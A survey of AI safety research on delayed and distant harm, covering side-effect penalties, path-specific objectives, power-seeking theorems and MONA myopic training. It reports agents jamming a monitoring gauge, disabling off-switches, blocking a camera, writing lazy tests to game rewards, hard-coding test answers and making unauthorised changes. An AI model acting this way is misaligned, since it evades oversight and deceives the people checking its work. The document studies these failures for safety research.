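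Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training such a system only on the effects it has through permitted causal paths. They call parts of the world "delicate" if an agent should not use them as a means to its goal. For the recommender, the delicate part is the user's state of mind, so the objective counts the clicks that the chosen posts would have received if the user's tastes had developed as they would under some default system.

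In a hypothetical example, gardening posts get 30 clicks a week for two weeks. Angry political posts get 25 in the first week, but they change the user's tastes and get 45 in the second.

| | Week 1 | Week 2, actual tastes | Week 2, default tastes | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening posts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Political posts | 25 | 45 | 25 | 70 | 50 |

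An ordinary recommender picks the political posts, but the path-specific one picks gardening because it earns no credit for the 20 clicks that came from changing the user. It excludes those clicks because of how they were caused, regardless of how late or far away they are. A shorter horizon would also have excluded them, along with every other effect in the second week.

The drawback is that the objective also omits harm along the excluded route. Suppose a third option, quizzes about symptoms of disease, gets 32 clicks a week and leaves the user anxious. The designers measure anxiety with a survey and subtract 20 points for it. The ordinary total is 64 − 20 = 44, so an ordinary recommender avoids the quizzes. But the path-specific objective computes the survey result as if the user's state of mind, which includes the anxiety, had followed its default course. This removes the penalty, so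 the quizzes score 64, more than either alternative.

A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to change the user but gives it no reason to avoid doing so. This works well when the main danger is deliberate manipulation and accidental harm is unlikely, but poorly when what needs protecting is easily damaged. Side-effect penalties take the opposite approach and penalize the change itself.

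The agent's behavior also depends on which causal path the designers exclude from the objective. At the pumping station with γ = 0.99, the agent discharged the water and jammed the gauge that would have recorded the harm. If the objective counts the reading that an unjammed gauge would have given, jamming gains nothing. Discharging is then worth −1.7 without jamming and −2.7 with it, so the agent does not discharge. If the designers instead exclude the path through the river, the harm doesn't count and the agent discharges. Either way, they need a causal diagram that contains the path they want to exclude. The agent can still benefit from fooling the gauge in a way that the diagram omits.

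### Causal distance in written rules

Developers of language models also give written guidance on how their models should treat harms that are more or less remote. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether Claude would be a distant cause or a direct contributor.

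Under the constitution, Claude should hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. The constitution compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who taught a lockpicking class to someone who then broke in. The first is more culpable, though both may have acted wrongly. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions also restrict Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the prohibition doesn't require it to prevent such attacks by others.

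The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out any use of the company's models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms, including terrorism and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. This includes helping a person who then causes the harm. The same principles ruled out "targeted or scaled" exclusion and manipulation, which covers harm aimed at a few people as well as harm spread across many.

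## Do side-effect penalties catch delayed and distant harm?

Nobody can list everything that an AI system should leave alone. A *side-effect penalty* avoids the need for such a list by taking reward away from the agent whenever it changes the world, whether or not anybody foresaw the change. Such a penalty could protect the people at the fifth pumping station even if the designers had never thought of them, but only if it counts changes along enough of the river and far enough into the future.

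Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β·d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The designer has two further choices to make. The *baseline* s′ is the state with which the penalty compares the actual one, and the *deviation measure* d turns the difference between them into a number.

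A robot crossing a room can save a moment by knocking over a vase, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would also rule out the omelette. With a suitable weight β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well if only the agent causes changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem when other things change too, using a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. The agent only has to reach a certain square, but the penalty gives it a reason to push the dish off the belt on the way, a behavior called *interference*.

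The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase instead, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore scores highest by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is known as *offsetting*.

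*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The agent incurs one penalty for the rescue, when it earns the reward, and no further penalty for leaving the vase alone afterwards.

### Two measures of deviation

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

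R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᵣᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of its own. An obvious deviation measure is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one.

*Relative reachability* instead counts everything that the agent has put out of reach:

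d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each of the |S| possible states x, this measures how much harder x is to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages the result over all states.

The penalty grows with the damage but soon levels off. In a room full of intact vases, with γᵣ = 1 and the inaction baseline, breaking one vase puts half of all combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, so breaking another ninety adds almost nothing. The penalty could level off in the same way for harm spread over many distant victims.

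*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not pursuing. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, its deviation measure is

d(s, s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

where 𝓡 is the set of goals and Vᵣ(s) is the best discounted return that the agent could get for goal r from state s. The goals can be random. The idea is that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified, and in one experiment five random goals were enough.

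The vertical bars mean that the penalty treats gains in ability the same as losses. This matters when an agent can disable its own off-switch, because doing so makes most goals easier to achieve. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone.

### Harm that comes after the comparison

A penalty that uses the stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Just after the action, the vase is as intact as it would be if the agent had done nothing, and the agent can still take it off the belt. The action has made almost no states unreachable, so the penalty is small. When the vase breaks, the penalty is small again because the baseline now starts with the vase on the belt, where it would break even if the agent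 did nothing.

In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of γ, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1−γ). Waiting a step is worth γ/(1−γ), since the agent could still disable the switch then. The penalty for disabling it now is the difference, which is 1. At γ = 0.996, the value they used in their experiments, a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

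Their remedy is the *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. The penalty compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first. Turner and colleagues compared the two at a single later moment, step 9. This comparison misses any harm that begins at step 10, however large, much as horizon truncation does. It can also miss harm that has ended by step 9. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list choosing a long enough window among this baseline's unsolved problems.

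Krakovna and colleagues avoid the single moment by comparing the rollouts at every future step, with shrinking weights. They replace each value Vₓ, whether it measures the reachability of a state or the attainability of a goal, with a *rollout value*:

RVₓ(s) = (1−γ) × [Vₓ(s₀) + γVₓ(s₁) + γ²Vₓ(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is s itself and sₖ is the state after k steps of inaction. If an action leaves Vₓ unchanged for D steps and then lowers it permanently by Δ, the rollout values differ by

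(1−γ) × (γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + …) × Δ = γᴰΔ

With a discount factor of γ, the penalty for permanent damage that begins D steps from now is γᴰ times the penalty for the same damage now. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.98 for a delay of 2 steps and 0.007 for a delay of 500. So a penalty meant to cover what the reward leaves out can give little weight to late effects, just as the reward does.

A designer could give the rollouts a higher γ than the task. At γ = 0.9999, damage 500 steps away keeps 95% of its weight. However, damage that starts immediately and lasts only ten steps would then count for 0.1% as much as permanent damage, down from about 10%. The simulation would also have to be accurate much further ahead.

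Some delayed harm registers early because these measures depend on what the agent can still bring about. If the agent throws a vase off a roof and can't catch it, every state with the vase back on its shelf immediately becomes unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty rises before the vase lands. Attainable utility also responds early, but discounting makes the response smaller for more distant harm. With γ = 0.99, a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step while the fifth station stays dry loses 13% of its value once a flood 200 steps away becomes unavoidable.

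### The open door

Even with a perfect rollout, a stepwise penalty can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent delayed harm, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized for the vase at that point, whether or not it then closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is part of the stepwise baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

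If the baseline instead runs from the start of the episode, the agent in the baseline never leaves the house and the vase stays intact, so the real agent is penalized for leaving the door open. The 2020 paper recommends this baseline for delayed effects. But it also brings back offsetting, because closing the door and returning the rescued vase to the belt both undo what the agent did. The designer wants the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back on the belt.

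Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a proposal to keep this baseline and reward the agent for every state in which the task remains done. An agent that put the vase back would then lose reward. They object that the reward may be large enough that the agent ignores harm that follows from the finished task, that many tasks have no finished state, and that the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. They would rather use a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and let the agent undo anything else.

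Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same window. The agent would then have a reason to close the door if the wind would break the vase within the window, but not to reverse changes from years ago, which other people may have come to rely on. The comparison would still miss damage that happens after the window ends.

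### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested every combination of baseline and measure on small grid worlds. Besides the sushi and vase levels, they used one in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, but then nobody can get it out. Pushing it right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable.

| Level and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
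|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | passes | passes | passes |
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | fails | passes | passes |
| Vase, unreachability | passes | passes only without discounting | passes |
| Vase, relative reachability | passes | passes only without discounting and if gains are free | passes |
| Vase, attainable utility | passes | fails or is unreliable | passes |
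| Box, unreachability | fails | fails | fails |
| Box, relative reachability or attainable utility | passes | passes | passes |

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three levels. But on a scale where 1 is ideal, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi level and 0.98 on the vase level, so these two levels mostly test whether the penalty causes new problems. Only the box level tests whether it prevents damage, and none of the three offers the agent a reward for causing harm that occurs much later.

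The researchers also tested eight values of β and chose the one that gave the best true performance, measured by a score hidden from the agent. Someone trying to prevent unforeseen harm would not have such a score.

Turner and colleagues' off-switch level comes closer to testing delay. AUP with rollouts left the switch alone. Without rollouts, a delay of two steps was enough to defeat AUP, which disabled the switch unless the penalty was so heavy that it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

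SafeLife is a harder environment, built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread for a long time. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) measured damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. On the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% as much damage as the same learning algorithm with no penalty. The figure was 63% on a building task with more green cells and about 75% on a task that involved removing cells. On a task with cells that appear at random, AUP caused 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward.

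These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. They vary a lot by task, though, and the damage score doesn't count harm after the episode ends. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state matched or beat AUP on damage in the three static tasks, but with random cells the agent using it usually earned no reward. When the team raised the weight of AUP's penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

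### How far the penalty reaches in space

Unlike an objective with a spatial discount factor, neither measure gives less weight to an effect because it is far away. Breaking a vase at the other end of the building makes as many states unreachable as breaking one next to the agent, as long as the state description includes the distant vase. Including more objects greatly increases the computation required. Relative reachability in its exact form compares all pairs of states, and adding ten vases multiplies the number of pairs by about a million.

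AUP needs only one learned value function for each auxiliary goal. In SafeLife, a single goal was enough. It was defined by the output of a small network that compressed the agent's view, a window of 25 by 25 cells around it. Damage outside this window can affect the penalty only through the learned values' predictions of what will come into view. Turner and colleagues (2019) found that when the discount factor γ was low, the penalty discouraged the agent from moving at all, because the auxiliary values then depended mainly on its immediate surroundings. On their box level, AUP worked best at about γ = 0.996.

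Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began with the whole world and asked what could safely be left out. Every action has effects that spread outward for ever, if only by moving atoms, so an exact description would make every action count as a huge change. They propose describing the world coarsely, with millions or billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all of them count as the same. The penalty is

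R = the maximum, over all worlds w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where V_w is the list of values in world w, X means that somebody switched the AI on, and ¬X means that the start signal failed. The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure Io.

The distant quantities are there to detect large impacts, so nobody needs to care about Io for its own sake. An AI that was taking over the solar system would have difficulty keeping all of these quantities unchanged. But a small harm, such as a flood at one pumping station, would be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations in the Shanghai exchange.

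Taking the maximum in the formula can also hide a large change that is spread over many outcomes. If the world would otherwise have ended up in one of 1,000 equally likely conditions, and the AI moves it to one of 1,000 different ones, no single probability changes by more than 0.001. Adding up the differences, instead of taking the largest, would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum might work.

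Measuring impact with probabilities helps exclude chaotic effects that the AI couldn't have predicted. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then tips a very close election. The effect is enormous, but it isn't meant to count as high impact, because the AI could not have predicted it and many other trivial events could have done the same. Another proposed measure is how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever been switched on. This measure doesn't discount delayed effects, which stop counting only when their traces are lost in the general noise.

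Methods that compare two single simulations don't show whether an action changed the probability of an outcome. If a storm hits a city in the simulation with the agent's action and misses it in the one without, the agent is penalised for the storm, even if the chance of a storm was 10% either way. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world almost any action then looks drastic, so the agent does nothing unless the penalty is too weak to stop real harm. The problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction. Using coarser variables helps only partly, because the weather affects those too. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, though in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that did so.

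A side-effect penalty can give the wrong result even when distant effects are predictable. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. A penalty that counts all physical change equally, at any distance, can therefore give more weight to a remote effect that nobody cares about than to a catastrophe, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

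### Other objections and some replies

That decision brings back part of the problem the penalty was supposed to avoid. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. At every value of β, it prefers a little toxic waste to a lot of harmless oxygen. It would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

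Naiff and Goel reply that learning what counts as a large change may still be easier than learning what people value. People who disagree about whether a change is good often agree that it is big. If the AI overestimates an impact, it becomes less useful rather than dangerous. Rough proxies can also work, because a change to the proxy usually comes with changes people do care about. They suggest training a model on human ratings of impact, but people may well misjudge effects that take years to appear.

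Doing nothing is not always a sensible default either. If an agent is driving along a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) note that the agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody has to define it for each task.

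Inaction rollouts have a similar flaw. An agent considering a jump has to evaluate it as if it would make no attempt to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. In the door example, the agent would then be penalized when it opened the door only if it planned to leave it open, though it could still change its plan once outside.

An agent can also cause harm through another agent. Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself can do. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent penalized for gaining power can avoid the penalty by building a second agent, outside its control, that isn't penalized. It might also persuade a person to act for it. Measures of the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, apply no matter who causes the change. But even under these measures, many AIs that each have a small impact could together have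 a large one.

Finally, the weight β is hard to set. A designer would naturally start with β high enough that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be very narrow or absent, so a designer could lower β in a million small steps while the agent stays inactive, and then find that the next step makes it dangerous. Delayed harm makes β even harder to set. Naiff and Goel observe that people may judge a setting safe because they can't foresee its long-term effects, even if the AI can.

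### Language-model agents

Recent work has moved from grid worlds to office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and software compared this list with every change the agent made. This comparison comes close to providing the record of unrequired changes that the AppWorld experiments lacked.

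The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked for clarification first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

The rate was higher when the target was connected to other items. It was 22.1% when the target belonged to a structure such as a recurring meeting or an email thread, and 21.0% when related items sat in different tools, compared with 9.4% when the target stood alone. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the connections may not have caused the difference. Telling three of the models to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but their task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

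A list of permissions partly avoids the delay problem, because a wrongly forwarded email counts as a side effect as soon as the agent sends it, and nobody has to predict what the recipient will do. But because the test ignores later consequences, it can't distinguish a harmless extra comment from one that ruins a contract months later, and it doesn't count an authorised change as a side effect even if the consequences are terrible.

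*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several smaller models, each rating the possible actions on a criterion such as honesty or harm. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The weight on the penalty rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, so the long-run rate of violations settles at or below a target.

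One experiment tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts. In one game, the unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to about 40.

Setting the weight automatically improves on tuning β by hand, but the method loses part of what AUP was designed to do. An auxiliary value function adds up future consequences, whereas a score includes only those the smaller model predicts. The violations in the game also concern only the action just taken, so the experiment didn't test delayed harm.

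Overman and Bayati prove a guarantee for feedback that arrives late. If every violation is reported within D steps, the delay adds at most D/(t+1) to the bound on the average violation rate after step t. For a delay of 200 steps, that is 20 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 2 points after 10,000. Somebody still has to observe the harm, and the agent may repeat it many times before the first report arrives. The guarantee is also a poor defence against rare catastrophes, as the paper acknowledges, because it only limits the average rate of violations. One disaster in 10,000 steps is a violation rate of 0.01%, well below every target they tested.

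## Is an AI with a short horizon safer?

A side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward when it changes the world but leaves its reasons for doing so in place, while shortening the horizon removes some of those reasons. If an agent gets no credit for later rewards, it gains nothing by arranging to receive them. At the pumping station with γ = 0.99, the agent gained by jamming the gauge because this hid a harm 200 steps away. With γ = 0, jamming reduces the agent's reward by 1 and gains it nothing, whatever the gauge would have shown later.

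But with γ = 0 the agent also discharges, because doing so gives an immediate reward of 5 and the flood downstream has no weight in its objective. A short horizon alone therefore stops the agent from tampering but makes it neglect later harm, and much of the debate is about whether designers can avoid both problems.

The term "discount rate of zero" can mislead. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* uses it to describe short-sighted agents with γ = 0, for which only the present step counts. In economics, it means the opposite, that a harm next century counts as much as the same harm today.

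### Why far-sighted agents tend to keep their options open

Many researchers expect far-sighted agents to seek money, equipment and survival, whatever their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this expectation into theorems. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over many possible reward functions R

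where V(s) is the best discounted return that the agent could get from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the factor in front stops the total from growing with γ. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

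The proofs work by swapping rewards. Suppose one branch of a fork contains a copy of everything in the other, plus more. For every reward function that makes the smaller branch better, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that makes the larger branch better, so the larger branch is better at least as often as the smaller one.

This holds at every γ, but few environments contain such exact copies. For agents that maximise average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1, only the states where the agent can end up have to match. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that stays on can usually reach many others, so most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal.

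The effect of γ is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose that an agent can either accept shutdown or walk through a corridor and settle permanently in one of nine rooms. Every place, including the shutdown state, has its own random reward between 0 and 1 per step. The share of reward functions that make it best to avoid shutdown is

0.5 × (1−γ) + 0.9 × γ

where 0.5 is the average reward in the corridor and 0.9 is the average reward in the best room. The share is 50% at γ = 0, 70% at γ = 0.5 and almost 90% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 the rooms don't matter, so the choice comes down to a coin toss. A short horizon removes the tilt towards survival, but half of the reward functions still favour avoiding shutdown.

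The horizon also affects which kind of power is useful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that agents might tend to gather short-term power when γ is near 0 and long-term power when γ is near 1. It also proves that at γ = 1 no action gives the agent more power than staying where it is. Long-run power includes everything the agent can eventually reach, so the agent can lose power by giving up options but can't gain more.

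These theorems cover optimal policies in finite problems that the agent can fully observe, but real systems rarely learn optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the optimality requirement. Its results apply to any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

A more serious objection is that the theorems give equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function, but, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers don't pick rewards at random. Every policy is also optimal for some reward function, even a policy that acts at random. Counting reward functions therefore can't show which behaviour training will produce. The theorems are a good reason to expect longer horizons to favour keeping options open, but they are little help in estimating how strong the effect will be in a particular system.

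### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is an attempt by researchers at Google DeepMind to keep the benefit of a short horizon without the neglect. At each step, training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No credit flows back from later steps. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, and can take weeks to reach a judgement if training happens offline. The main restriction is that approval must not depend on what the action actually led to.

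Farquhar and colleagues' theorem on control incentives implies that the agent has no incentive to control later states, because later rewards don't count towards an action's score. But the score does include approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

In the pumping station example, suppose the overseer knows about the harm and gives discharging an approval of −6.7, the harm's discounted value at γ = 0.99. Discharging then scores 5 − 6.7 = −1.7 and refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses. Jamming the gauge lowers the score by 1 and doesn't raise approval, because approval depends on the harm the overseer expects, not on the gauge. But if the overseer has never heard of the fifth station, discharging scores 5 and the agent discharges.

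How well MONA accounts for long-term consequences depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return the best possible policy would earn from the next state onward, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals the return a human expert would earn from that state onward, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state. It improves on the expert by choosing the best action at each step, whereas simple imitation would copy the expert's mistakes.

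### Writing tests that are easy to pass

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return through two or more steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues created an example using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, and Python programming problems. The model first wrote ten test cases for a problem, and a fixed model graded them for validity and correctness but not coverage. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. It could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that all had the same answer, then writing a trivial program that always returned that answer.

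Some made-up scores show why the two training methods differ. Suppose that varied tests get a grade of 0.95 and the program passes 60% of them, while lazy tests get a grade of 0.9 and the program passes them all. The experiment gave the grade a weight of 0.1. Leaving out minor penalties, the two methods credit the test-writing step as follows:

| | Varied tests | Lazy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.095 + 0.6 = 0.695 | 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 |
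| MONA | 0.095 | 0.09 |

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same rewards. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than MONA's but wrote worse programs, which did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Agents under both methods tried the cheating strategy during training, but MONA gave them no incentive to keep using it.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left training something to improve. They believe this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. MONA's success also depended on the grader not scoring simple tests higher for being easier to get right. If it had, MONA would have favoured them too.

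In another experiment, agents reviewed loan applications with instructions to ignore the applicant's nationality. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made decisions that depended on nationality anyway, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

### Lengthening the horizon in a camera world

Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer horizons, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. If the agent blocks the camera's view, it can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. If the intended route took 10 steps and the blocking route took 30, the returns would be 0.90 and 1.70.

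The researchers varied the number of steps, M, over which training added up rewards. Training ignored later rewards and used the overseer's approval in their place, which is a form of horizon truncation. With a horizon of one step and perfect approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it learned to block the camera.

They also added noise to the approval. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. A designer would still have to find that horizon. This is easy when anyone can see whether the agent has blocked the camera, but much harder when nobody knows what the hack would look like.

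Heath (2026) followed this up in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data the original team released for a neural-network version, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. MONA with perfect approval never hacked the reward and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

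That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hacking back, so it is still unclear whether MONA stays safe when the overseer is a learned model.

### Foresight against hindsight

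MONA bans using outcomes, but in the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues made chatbots more honest by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Farquhar and colleagues tried a form of hindsight in the loan task. They had a frozen model complete each episode and used the result as approval for the agent's step. Multi-step hacking returned, and the loan decisions again depended on nationality. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but the agent could still gain by influencing the frozen model.

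Approval can depend on outcomes to a greater or lesser degree. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task after this action | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The prediction may be wrong |
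| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Similar incentives to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

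They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. So far, the order is based mostly on argument, though the loan result supports it at one point. Heath's software should let researchers test more of it.

MONA and hindsight address different failures. A chatbot that wrongly describes a television as an 8K set needs only one step to deceive the rater. MONA doesn't prevent this, as Farquhar and colleagues say, because the false claim wins the rater's approval. Hindsight helps because the evaluator learns that the set isn't 8K. But hindsight also rewards an agent for outcomes that look good even when nobody understands how the agent produced them, and MONA removes that incentive.

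The choice between foresight and hindsight therefore depends largely on whether people can judge the action or its outcome more reliably. Shoppers can judge the outcome more easily, because a missing feature is hard to notice during a sales talk but obvious once they open the box. At the pumping station, the action is easier to judge, because jamming the gauge looks suspicious but makes the outcome look excellent. For shopping advice, the case for hindsight is stronger because a trial with people supports it, while the evidence against hindsight comes from one artificial task. Farquhar and colleagues are more concerned with future systems whose strategies people can't follow. For those, they would rather use foresight and deal with single-step deception separately, for instance through tools that help people evaluate an AI's work.

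### What a short-sighted agent neglects

Keeping options open makes an agent harder to switch off, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid damaging things. Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest, by their account, that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. An agent with γ = 0 doesn't have this reason.

The same goes for anything that wears out. Suppose that running the pumps at full power earns 6 a day and destroys them after 30 days, while normal use earns 5 a day indefinitely. An agent with γ = 0 per day runs them at full power. An agent prefers to preserve them only if its γ is above about 0.94. If the pumps are destroyed, whoever depends on the station in the second month will have no working pumps, and this may be long after the agent's work has ended.

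With MONA, the overseer has to supply this concern for the future, which is difficult. Suppose an agent emails a supplier. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer can wait for the reply before rewarding or penalising the agent, and training then passes the credit back to the decision to send the email. MONA's overseer has to judge whether the email was a good idea before the supplier replies.

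MONA also limits how good the agent can become. The AI program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood its value only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be hard or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it. MONA can't distinguish brilliant strategies from harmful ones when nobody understands them, so it rules out both. In Go, ruling them out would have no benefit, since the rules define winning perfectly. It makes more sense where the reward is a poor measure of what people want.

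Single-step hacks also remain possible. In the programming task, the model could write code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers, which takes no planning across steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. That might be a tight limit for a very capable system, because a single long program could do a great deal of damage when it runs. An earlier proposal, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a short-sighted learner with a physical box around the computer. A box restricts how far an action's effects can spread, which a short horizon does not do.

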